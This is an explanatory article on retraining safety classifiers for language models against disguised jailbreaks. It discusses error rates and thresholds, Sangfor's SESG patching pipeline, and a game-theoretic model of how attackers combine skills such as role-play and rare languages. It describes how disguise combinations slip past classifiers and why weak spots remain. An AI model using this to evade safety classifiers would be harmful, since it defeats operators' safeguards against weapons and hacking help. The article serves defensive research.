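# Retraining safety classifiers on specific combinations of attack skills

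## Safety classifiers and attacks that combine several skills

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a request to an AI model, the answer, or both as harmful or harmless, so that the operator can block the harmful ones. The AI model it screens is called the guarded model. Operators of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use safety classifiers mainly to keep people from getting help with things like biological weapons and hacking. They also train the guarded model to refuse such requests, and the classifier is a further barrier when that training fails.

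Attackers respond by disguising their requests. A request may be written in a rare language, as a scene in a play, or both. When a disguise gets past the classifier, the defender can train the classifier further on examples of it. This further training is called a patch, by analogy with software repair. How much a patch protects depends on how many disguises exist and how much training against one helps against the others.

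### What a classifier takes in and puts out

Many safety classifiers are small language models. A typical example is Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it receives a task description, a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the dialogue to be judged. It returns a verdict with a harm category and, when it judges an answer, a line stating whether that answer was a refusal. Some classifiers also judge the reasoning that certain models write out before they answer, and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, includes this reasoning.

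The classifier's yes-or-no verdict depends on a numerical score. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a classifier for one local language setting, uses the probability of the first output token to calculate the score, which estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it.

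An input classifier checks the request before the guarded model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found weaknesses in both. A harmful request can be split into fragments that each look harmless, and an answer in code words looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request. They address these weaknesses with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request, batch by batch as the model generates it, and can stop the answer midway.

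Running a capable classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic's system starts with a linear probe, which is essentially a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes internally. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of live traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and a weighted mix of the two classifiers' scores decided those cases. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the internal activations of two of its GPT-5.6 models, and these can intervene during generation.

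When a classifier blocks a response from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model normally answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model takes in, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

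Two error rates describe a classifier at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes them as conditional probabilities. With y = 1 for a harmful input and f = 1 for a block, the miss rate is Pr(f = 0 | y = 1), and the false alarm rate is one minus the harmless pass rate Pr(f = 0 | y = 0). Each rate is calculated from only one kind of input, so neither depends on how common harmful requests are.

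The F1 score does depend on it. It runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both kinds of error:

F1 = 100 × 2B / (2B + A + M)

where B is the number of harmful inputs blocked, A the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. Suppose that 10,000 requests arrive, of which 100 are harmful, and that an invented classifier scores them all once. The operator tries two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.8 |
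|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 495 | 99 |
| Harmless requests let through | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| F1 score | 26.3 | 46.3 |

At the lower threshold, the system blocks 585 requests, of which only 90 are harmful. False alarms outnumber correct blocks even at a false alarm rate of 5%, because there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. The higher threshold has a better F1 score, even though it lets through four times as many harmful requests, because F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. An operator worried about biological weapons would consider a miss worse.

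The ranking of the two thresholds also reverses when the mix of requests in the test set changes. If the same classifier is tested on 100 harmful and only 100 harmless requests, and its error rates at each threshold stay the same, F1 is 92.3 at the lower threshold and 74.5 at the higher one. Research test sets are usually much closer to this even mix than to live traffic, so a classifier with an F1 score in the nineties can still annoy many honest users by flagging their harmless requests.

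In practice, operators often start by deciding what rate of false alarms they will accept. The procedure in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) is to collect harmless prompts, score them, and, for an accepted rate α, set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, so that a share α of the harmless prompts lies above it. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, the 9,900 harmless requests in the example would produce about ten false alarms. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

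Developers can also set a threshold by starting from the harmful requests it would miss. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which guarantees that no known example gets through but doesn't cover new ones. It sets another at the best overall balance of the two error rates. Anthropic leans towards caution with Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers still block. At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

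A threshold maintains its false alarm rate only on inputs like those used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated a detector called MTK, which works from the guarded model's internal state, to a 5% false alarm rate on curated instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the guarded model. Subject matter also affects the rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier generation of Anthropic's system, reports a false alarm rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set.

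Miss rates vary just as much with the kind of attack. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely available classifier from Meta, missed 15% of a curated set of harmful requests at a 9% false alarm rate. The classifier missed 46% of instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads while working, at a 10% false alarm rate.

An average detection rate can hide a family of attacks (a group that shares one underlying method) that a classifier rarely catches. After Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on real prompts, it caught an average of 74% across twelve attack families on one guarded model, but only 0.2% of one of those families. On another guarded model, detection of that same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the scores of those attacks were clustered just under the threshold. A small change in the threshold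 can therefore greatly change the miss rate, even if the classifier is no better at recognizing the attack.

### Intents, skills and their combinations

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker's intent, which is the goal behind a request, from the skills used to disguise it. Each skill is one way of disguising an intent, such as role-play, metaphor or an uncommon language. A skill combination is a set of k skills used in one request.

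A book club's chatbot might be required not to reveal how this month's novel ends. A member's intent is to learn the ending. The member could ask in Welsh, or ask for a fable in which animals stand in for the characters. Each of these uses one skill, and asking in Welsh for such a fable combines two. The intent stays the same while the text changes, and the classifier receives only the text. Nothing in the text separates the intent from the skills, so the classifier has to recognise the intent through the skills.

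The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of skills. There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose k skills from n if order does not matter. Ten skills give 45 pairs and 120 triples. Twenty give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so doubling the number of skills produces more than nine times as many triples. Each combination can also go with any intent, so 50 intents and 120 triples make 6,000 patterns on which a classifier might do well or badly. Wu and colleagues base a game on this count, in which a defender with a limited budget spreads effort over all the patterns.

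In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found that combinations of simple disguises got past the chatbots of the time far more often than most single disguises did. They suggested that combinations might be the hardest attacks to defend against.

The raw count of combinations overstates the danger somewhat, because a disguised request must still be intelligible to the guarded model and produce a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions. The model got 74.2% right without disguise, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Combining more skills can ruin the answer, though some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others. The count also overstates the defender's work if training on one combination improves detection of similar ones.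 This spillover is called transfer, and its size has to be measured.

### Why defenders retrain the classifier

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why Sangfor, a Chinese security company, responds to a new disguise by updating a separate classifier rather than retraining the guarded model. The guarded model's refusals are built into its weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, and changing those is expensive. The classifier has 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the models such classifiers protect. Adapting it to one new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and the company can go back to the old version if the new one performs badly. The guarded model doesn't change, so nobody has to check again whether it still writes good code or prose.

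Anthropic has repeatedly updated its safety classifiers. In June 2026 a report by Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Staff rewrote the rules behind the classifier, produced new training data from them and retrained it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a further update, with around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session, partly because Anthropic now permits the search for software vulnerabilities.

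An operator can change the classifier in OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* without retraining it, by editing the written policy it reasons from. But OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and reasoning from a policy takes time and computing power. Retraining a small model therefore remains attractive for a fast check on every request.

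### Three tests of a patch

A patch that stops only the requests in its training data is useless, because an attacker can get past it by changing a few words. There are three tests for a patch, each harder to pass than the last.

The easiest test uses new examples of the trained pattern. If the book club patches its classifier with Welsh fables about this month's novel, the test uses other Welsh fables about the same novel. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on AI agents, includes such a test, in which every kind of attack appears in both the training and the test data. The paper treats the result as a ceiling, a measure of how well the detector fits the collection.

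The next level is unseen variants, which are changed versions of an attack method in the training data, such as Breton in place of Welsh or a fable in verse. Ming and colleagues test on both levels. One group of their test sets comes from live traffic, excluding the examples that seeded the patch. For the disguises, they built a second group by reproducing published attacks that use the same kind of disguise but were not used in training.

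The hardest test uses unseen families, which are attack methods with no examples in the training data. For the book club, that might be a crossword whose solution gives away the ending. The usual design leaves out one family at a time. The study of AI agents sorts its attacks into seven families, trains a detector on six and tests it on the seventh. It also leaves out of training the harmless records from the machines on which the seventh family ran, so that the detector cannot succeed by recognising the machine. Wei and colleagues found an early failure on unseen families in a guarded model's own safety training. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack they tried, but some other attack worked for each harmful request in their main test set.

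The difficulty of the third test depends on how the researcher divides attacks into families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false alarms. However, all four families try to make a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions, and a detector may recognize that shared goal whatever the method. The result is therefore much more encouraging for a defender protecting one secret than for one who must cover many intents. Skill combinations also make attacks harder to sort into families. If the training data included Welsh requests and fables but no Welsh fables, a Welsh fable would be a new combination of familiar skills.

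The threshold needs to be checked on all three levels, because retraining also shifts the scores of harmless requests. A patched classifier may catch more attacks only because it now blocks more requests of every kind. Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold to meet the same limit on false alarms each time they changed the data behind a detector, and a before-and-after comparison of a patch needs the same correction.

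## How a classifier is retrained on one attack pattern

Since April 2026, Sangfor has used a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails) to update its commercial safety classifier. Ming and colleagues, who built the system, describe each stage of an update. Staff first confirm that an attack pattern is getting past the classifier. Language models then write thousands of training examples of it, and automatic checks remove the bad ones. A new version of the classifier trains on the rest and replaces the old one if it passes a set of tests.

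A round of SESG can start from either of two classifier failures. In the first, the classifier misses a familiar intent because it appears in an unfamiliar disguise, such as classical Chinese or mathematical notation. In the second, the classifier lets a plainly worded request through because its training data didn't cover the subject, as happened with requests for help with gambling. Attackers who combine skills exploit the first failure, but some of the best evidence about SESG's design comes from the second.

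### Finding what gets past

Sangfor's security staff collect new disguises manually from customer reports, internal attack exercises, research preprints and security forums, because disguises vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable.

Customers also report new harmful subjects. A bank, for example, might notice that gambling requests are getting through. For these, SESG has an automatic search as well, which looks in live traffic for conversations unlike anything in the training data. An embedding model turns each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SESG then finds the ten training examples x′ nearest to x and averages their distances from it:

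s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If the ten nearest examples have an average similarity of 0.9, the novelty score is 0.1, and if the average is 0.6, the score is 0.4.

SESG scores every training example against the rest of the training data and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1% of familiar traffic would exceed that threshold, so a second filter groups similar high-scoring conversations and alerts staff only when a group has at least 30 members. Because the score measures only unfamiliarity, staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. SESG recalculates the threshold after each patch, and a subject the classifier has learned no longer counts as new.

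*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removes the human decision from this step. Its classifier, built on the small language model GPT-2, measures how far a request lies from the average harmless and the average harmful training request, adjusting for how widely the training requests spread in each direction. A request far from both triggers an update. In a test on ten published disguises, this method flagged 95.5% of the disguised requests, and 96.8% of the requests it flagged were disguised.

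Such a trigger depends on attacks looking odd. Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's classifier. It never triggered on false claims about which country a territory belongs to or on dangerous safety advice, because both consist of ordinary sentences. On the other four threats, it flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples.

Human confirmation also protects the training data. An attacker who could feed examples into a fully automatic loop might teach the classifier to let harmful requests through, and Ming and colleagues keep the human check partly for that reason. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, similarly requires developers or security analysts to review misclassified traffic before it changes the defence.

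### From 30 examples to 4,000

Once staff confirm a threat, they write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples. The description explains how the threat works and what doesn't count as part of it. For example, the description for classical Chinese excludes modern text with a few archaic words. The one for gambling separates text that helps someone gamble from text that discusses gambling, regulates it or warns against it.

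For a disguise, a language model reads this material and derives a set of operators, which are rules for rewriting a text in the style of the disguise. SESG applies them to seeds, which are plain requests that Sangfor's staff have already labelled. The pool holds more than 50,000 harmful and more than 50,000 harmless seeds. A new training example is

x = (oₖ ∘ … ∘ o₁)(s)

where s is the seed and o₁ to oₖ are the operators, applied one after another starting with o₁. The example keeps the seed's label.

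The book club from earlier could use two operators, "retell as a fable" and "translate into Welsh". Applying both to a question about how the novel ends produces a Welsh fable labelled harmful, while applying them to a question about when the club next meets produces one labelled harmless. Nobody has to label the fables, because the operators are supposed to change only a question's form, so each fable keeps the label given to the original question's intent.

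Too much disguise can make the harmful intent unrecognizable, so that a reader could take the example for a real historical or literary discussion. SESG discards such examples and sparingly uses the operators most likely to produce them.

SESG uses a different mix of operators for each example, so the classifier is trained on many combinations of a disguise's parts. But each disguise has its own set of operators, and SESG has no step that mixes operators from different sets. Separate patches for Welsh and for fables would therefore not deliberately include fables written in Welsh, and protection against those would depend on how well training on each disguise transfers to the combination.

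For new harmful subjects, language models imitate the 30 examples, with no need for operators, and vary the topic within the subject, for instance from one casino game to another. In both cases SESG uses three models from different developers (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1), partly for variety and partly because each refuses to write some of the examples. A round produces about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, and normally half in Chinese and half in English.

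### Why half of the examples are harmless

If every Welsh fable in the training data were harmful, the classifier could label them all correctly by blocking Welsh fables, without recognising the intent behind them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the general case, in which a surface feature predicts the label better than intent does, so training can succeed on that feature alone.

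Li and colleagues tested whether words common in attacks cause false alarms in five filters that screen for prompt injection, which is text planted to override an operator's instructions. They ran the filters on 113 harmless requests containing such words, then removed the words and ran the filters again. The share flagged fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI v2 and from 11.5% to 1.7% for Meta's PromptGuard 2. A third filter flagged about 87% either way, so trigger words explain only some of the false alarms. The researchers suggest adding harmless requests that resemble attacks to the training data, but they didn't test this.

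The best test of whether retraining on an attack pattern causes refusals of harmless requests comes from language models rather than the classifiers that guard them. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, retrained two small Llama models to refuse disguised harmful requests. The models refused 14% to 22% of harmless requests in similar disguises before the training and 74% to 94% afterwards. Training on plain harmless requests instead raised the refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the disguised harmful examples rather than from retraining itself.

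The researchers then alternated disguised harmful requests with disguised harmless ones in the training data. The refusal rate for harmless requests fell to between 30% and 72%, while the success rate of attacks rose by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with training on harmful requests alone. Adding the harmless examples reversed much of the earlier increase in refusals, but both models still refused more disguised harmless requests than before any training.

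The data came from a collection that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced before SESG. That collection already included disguised harmless requests to limit this kind of over-refusal.

Yang and colleagues updated their AdaptiveGuard classifier only on disguised harmful requests, one at a time. It took a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a disguise. After being updated on all ten disguises, the classifier caught every held-out attack, including those in Zulu. However, the researchers checked for false alarms only on undisguised requests. A classifier that blocked everything in Zulu would have done equally well on both tests, so the results can't show whether AdaptiveGuard had learned to recognise harmful requests in Zulu or only the language itself.

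Sangfor's patch for role-play almost entirely corrected false alarms. The original classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play requests in the test set but blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. The patched classifier caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. A defender who looked only at the original miss rate would have seen almost nothing to fix. The original false alarm rate was probably much lower in normal use, because the test set deliberately included harmless traffic that the classifier had wrongly blocked.

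For a new disguise, most of the harmless training examples are ordinary safe requests in that disguise, but 20% to 30% must be hard cases that resemble harmful requests. For a new subject, all of the harmless examples must be hard cases. A question about how banks detect illegal payments, for instance, shares much of its vocabulary with a question about managing money at a casino. If the harmless requests were about cooking, the classifier could separate them from harmful ones by topic alone.

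### Checking labels and coverage

The generated examples contain mistakes, so before training, SESG checks that each one has the right format and then that its label is correct. Hard cases make the second check difficult. For example, a betting guide and a warning about gambling can share most of their wording, and a language model asked only "is this harmful?" tends to flag both or clear both.

SESG therefore turns the staff's description of the threat into two checklists. The first is for finding innocent examples labelled harmful, such as an academic discussion of probability. The second is for finding disguised harm in examples labelled harmless, such as a betting guide written as neutral analysis. Examples that fail go back to the writing stage for repair.

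Other checks apply to the batch as a whole. A batch for a new disguise must cover all ten categories of harm in Sangfor's policy, from terrorism to insults. Otherwise the classifier might learn to recognise classical Chinese requests about explosives but miss those about fraud. The batch must also have the right share of hard harmless cases. If it falls short on either requirement, the writing stage produces more examples.

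These checks share a weakness because the models that write the examples and the checklists that judge them both depend on the same description. If that description draws a line in the wrong place, the mistake would pass through every stage. The two hours or so that staff spend on the description and its examples therefore matter more than the short time suggests.

### Keeping the mistakes and some of the easy examples

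The current classifier already handles part of the batch correctly. SESG asks it to judge every example eight times, with some randomness in its answers, and records the number of wrong verdicts e and the average probability p̄ that the classifier gave to its verdict. An example is hard if

e ≥ 1 or p̄ ≤ 0.8

and easy otherwise. The second condition catches examples on which the classifier was right but unsure.

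SESG keeps every hard example. For the label that the classifier handles worse, it also keeps one easy example for every four hard ones, and for the other label, one for every two. If a label has too few easy examples to meet its ratio, SESG keeps them all.

The two rates differ because a classifier tends to make mostly one kind of mistake on a new threat. The original classifier let most harmful gambling requests through, so the hard examples for gambling were mainly harmful. On role-play, it blocked too many harmless requests, so the hard examples were mainly harmless. Training only on hard examples would make the classifier overcorrect. The extra easy examples from the class it already handles well reduce this overcorrection and help it keep its accuracy on that class.

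Ming and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the training examples. On gambling requests, the results were as follows.

| Examples kept | Number | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 0 | 57.42% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 10.08% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Hard and some easy, rates reversed | 2,980 | 3.36% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
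| Full batch | 4,000 | 3.08% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Hard and some easy, chosen rates | 2,740 | 1.12% | 1.50% | 98.61 |

The chosen rates did slightly better than the full batch, making about 10 errors instead of 19 on a test set of 357 harmful and 399 harmless requests. On role-play, they scored about the same, with 98.44 for the chosen rates and 98.46 for the full batch. The safer conclusion is that SESG can discard a third or more of a batch without losing accuracy. The saving grows over time because every later version trains on all the examples kept so far.

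Reversing the rates did more harm, even though it kept more examples. The mix of role-play examples helps explain why. The totals that Ming and colleagues give imply about 1,104 hard harmless examples and 570 hard harmful ones. The training set has 1.6 harmless examples for every harmful one with the chosen rates, and 2.3 with the rates reversed. A classifier trained on a larger share of harmless examples should be more likely to let requests through. The miss rate did rise, from 2.3% to 4.7%, while the false alarm rate fell slightly.

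Training on hard examples alone gave the worst results on both threats. Ming and colleagues report that it lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points, but that figure may be too high for role-play. Their printed F1 score for role-play, 89.37, is identical to the detection rate next to it, while the two error rates give an F1 of about 93.6. With that score, the drop would be about 5 points.

In their mixed training, Gupta and colleagues also tried choosing the harmful requests that most often defeated the model, instead of a random selection. This cut the success rate of attacks by about 3 points but raised refusals of disguised harmless requests by 11 to 19 points. They selected only the harmful requests for difficulty, and SESG's two rates are meant to limit this kind of imbalance.

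### Training and the release rule

SESG retrains from the Qwen3 base model rather than from the version in use. It trains all the model's weights on all the data kept so far, including the original set of about 200,000 records, which takes about six hours on eight high-end processors. A bad patch doesn't affect later versions, and old threats stay in the training data. Training only on the new threat would take less compute, but it could weaken detection of earlier ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead avoids that problem by training a separate model for each new threat and adding a router that assigns each request to a model.

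Under the release rule, the new version of the classifier can replace the old one if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the round returns to the writing stage for new examples.

A classifier that falls short of the release rule after the first stage of training goes to a second stage, which uses reinforcement learning. The classifier answers each example eight times, and the training reinforces the higher-scoring answers. It penalizes misses more than false alarms and gives the most weight to examples the classifier still gets wrong. If the classifier still falls short of the release rule, the round returns to the writing stage. If retraining keeps failing on a threat, staff take over work on it.

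Two of the six published rounds needed the second stage. It raised the score on classical Chinese from 92.65 to 96.65 and on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44. In the role-play round, it also raised the scores on all four earlier threats by 1.4 to 2.7 points, because this stage uses the accumulated data and not only the new batch.

The rule compares each version only with the one just before it, so the score on an old threat could in principle drop by up to 5 points in every round. That hasn't happened so far. The score on classical Chinese was 96.65 after its own patch and 96.24 five patches later.

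### Speed and record

A patch takes 16 to 24 hours, and staff work only the first two. Writing the 4,000 examples then takes about five hours, checking and selecting them takes three, and training takes six. The second stage of training, when needed, adds eight hours. Sangfor's staff took 40 to 90 hours to do the same job by hand, labelling new data and retraining several times.

Neither figure includes the time before anyone notices the threat. When a new harmful subject has to be found through the novelty score, staff receive an alert only after at least 30 similar conversations. A disguise may circulate for much longer before staff learn of it.

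Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats needed a patch, and SESG patched 14 of them in about two months. Staff had previously patched three or four a month. Ming and colleagues publish F1 scores for SESG and AdaptiveGuard on six of the threats.

| Threat | Original classifier | After its SESG patch | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (disguise) | 72.68 | 96.65 | 93.59 |
| Role-play (disguise) | 84.13 | 98.44 | 94.49 |
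| Mathematical notation (disguise) | 57.95 | 97.00 | 92.52 |
| False territorial claims (subject) | 21.56 | 98.98 | 18.80 |
| Dangerous safety advice (subject) | 60.96 | 99.21 | 70.05 |
| Gambling (subject) | 52.42 | 98.61 | 86.35 |

AdaptiveGuard scored low on territorial claims and safety advice because its trigger never fired on either. On the other four threats, Ming and colleagues gave it all the examples SESG had written, including those its own trigger hadn't flagged. With those examples, it came within 5 points of SESG on all three disguises, although its updates adjust only a small set of added weights. This suggests that much of SESG's advantage on disguises comes from the examples, and comparatively little from how the classifier trains on them.

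These figures come from the vendor. Two of the authors work at Sangfor, the lead author did the research as an intern there, and the same team ran the comparison with AdaptiveGuard. The team has released its test sets, so other researchers can check how public classifiers score on them, but they can't check the deployment record. The team also appears to have used these test sets to make its release decisions. If so, a patch had to score at least 95 to appear in the table as finished.

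SESG failed on one threat, an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training language models. After two failed attempts, staff took over. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the models that write the training examples, which they say are weak in such languages and so lower the quality of the whole batch.

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a classifier built by Singapore's government technology agency. The team had a language model translate local comments into Malay and Tamil for training, but removed the translations because they lowered the classifier's F1 score. After a manual review, the team suspected that the language model had either lost the offensive meaning or failed to account for the context. If an operator loses the harmful intent in this way, the example keeps a label that no longer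 fits, and label checks may miss the error when the checking model is weak in the same language.

Other developers face the same difficulty. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that recent classifiers covering 17 and 119 languages rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data. Using an uncommon language is one of the simplest skills for an attacker to add to a combination, and automatic patching has the least reliable data for these languages.

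## A model of a defender with a limited budget

Sangfor patched 14 new threats in about two months, but just ten skills can form 120 combinations of three. A defender who can't patch every combination has to choose which ones to leave less protected. Wu and colleagues model this choice as a game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The defender spreads a fixed amount of effort over skill combinations, and the attacker then uses the least protected one.

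### Effort, transfer and accuracy

Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals Service have used games of this kind to plan patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a defender has too few resources to protect every target and an attacker observes how the defender allocates them before choosing one target. In Wu and colleagues' game, each target is an intent paired with a skill combination, and the defender protects it with effort such as further training.

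Suppose the book club's chatbot has two secrets: how this month's novel ends and which novel comes next. An attacker's intent i occurs with probability p(i), for example 70% for the ending and 30% for the next title. The attacker disguises the intent with s, one of the N available combinations of k skills.

Before that, the defender assigns an effort r(i,s), which is zero or more, to each intent and combination. The budget c limits the total:

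Σ r(i,s) ≤ c

In the simplest case, one unit of effort trains the classifier to catch every request that follows one pattern. A defender with a budget of 10 can then fully patch ten patterns.

Training on one combination, t, may also help with another, s. The number T(t→s) is the accuracy that s gains from each unit of effort on t. These numbers form the transfer matrix T, with a row for each combination that the defender trains on and a column for each combination that benefits. The accuracy on an intent and combination is

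a(i,s) = min{1, Σₜ T(t→s) r(i,t)}

The sum adds the direct effect of training on s to everything that transfers from other combinations. It is capped at 1 because a classifier can't catch more than all of the requests. If the book club spends half a unit each on Welsh fables and Welsh verse, and T from Welsh verse to Welsh fables is 0.4, its accuracy on Welsh fables is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

An attacker scores 1 for a request that gets through and 0 for one that doesn't. The attacker's average score, J, is therefore the share of attacks that succeed.

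### Why the weakest combination decides the outcome

For a given intent, the share of attacks that the defender stops is an average of the accuracies a(i,s), weighted by how often the attacker uses each combination. Such an average can never be lower than the smallest accuracy in it. An attacker who knows the accuracies can bring it down to exactly that value by always using the weakest combination. The defender should therefore choose the efforts that make these minimums as large as possible, and the outcome is

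J* = 1 − max Σ p(i) minₛ a(i,s)

where the maximum is over all ways of spending the budget.

In an example with one intent, ten skills form 45 pairs, and each defender has a budget of 10 with no transfer between pairs. One defender patches ten pairs completely and ignores the other 35. Another spreads the effort evenly and reaches 22% accuracy on every pair. Both average 22% accuracy, so an attacker who picks pairs at random gets through 78% of the time against either. An attacker who knows the accuracy on each pair gets through every time against the first defender, but still only 78% of the time against the second.

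SESG works like the first defender, because it normally keeps working on a threat until the classifier scores at least 95 on it. This makes sense if attackers mostly reuse the disguises already in circulation, which Sangfor's staff collect, but it works badly against an attacker who searches for disguises the staff haven't seen. An even spread may also be hard to achieve. An airport can give every gate a 22% chance of a patrol by moving its guards at random, but developers have no equally simple way to make a classifier catch 22% of each kind of attack.

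Few attackers know a classifier's accuracy on every combination. Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption, that attackers are well informed, in their own proposals. They defend it as cautious because a defence that works against such attackers should also work against others.

### The result without transfer

When training on a combination helps only with that combination, a(i,s) equals r(i,s), and the outcome follows in two steps. Let B(i) be the total effort on intent i. The smallest of N numbers can't exceed their average, so the lowest accuracy for that intent is at most B(i)/N, and an even spread achieves this. The defender then has to maximise Σ p(i) B(i)/N. A unit of effort on intent i adds p(i)/N to this sum, so the defender does best by spending everything on the most likely intent. This gives

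J* = 1 − (c/N) max p(i)

The formula holds when c is no larger than N. Wu and colleagues assume this, so the budget never exceeds what is needed to protect one intent completely. The results for one intent, ten skills and a budget of 10 are as follows.

| Skills per request | Combinations (N) | Accuracy on each | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 45 | 22% | 78% |
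| 3 | 120 | 8% | 92% |

The same budget that stops every single-skill attack would stop only one in twelve attacks that combine three skills. To stop every three-skill attack, the defender would need a budget of 120, or 1,140 if attackers had 20 skills to choose from. These success rates are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who combines two skills would get through at least once in two tries 95% of the time.

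The defender does worse as the number of intents grows, and worst when all intents are equally likely. The attacker's success rate is then 1 − c/(N × the number of intents). With 50 intents, 120 triples and a budget of 10, 99.8% of attacks would succeed. Wu and colleagues conclude that a larger budget isn't enough, and propose misleading the attacker about where the weak points are.

The advice to defend a single intent is right, though it looks odd. If the book club followed it against pairs of skills, it would spend its whole budget of 10 on the ending and nothing on the next title, and 84% of all attacks would succeed. *Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025) presents an earlier version of the game, in which the optimal defense divides the budget in proportion to p(i). If the book club did that, 87% of attacks would succeed.

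However, that advice works only if attackers never change their intent. A member who would be happy with either secret could ask for the next title and always succeed. Against such an attacker, the book club should spread its effort over both secrets and all 45 pairs, which stops 11% of attacks. The result is the same for two equally likely intents, so that formula also covers attackers who can choose their intent freely.

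Wu and colleagues include the importance of each intent in the weights p(i), along with its frequency, so an operator could give a rare request for help with a biological weapon more weight than a common request for an insult. This would change which intent the defender protects, but the solution would still leave all the others unprotected.

### How much transfer changes the result

Adding transfer improves the defender's result. If the defender spreads a budget of c evenly over all N combinations for one intent, each combination gets c/N. When every column of T has the same sum L, the accuracy on every combination is Lc/N, up to the cap of 1. With a column sum of 3.2 and a budget of 10, accuracy on pairs is 3.2 × 10/45, or 71%, so 29% of attacks succeed, compared with 78% without transfer. Accuracy on triples is 27%, so 73% of attacks succeed, compared with 92% without transfer.

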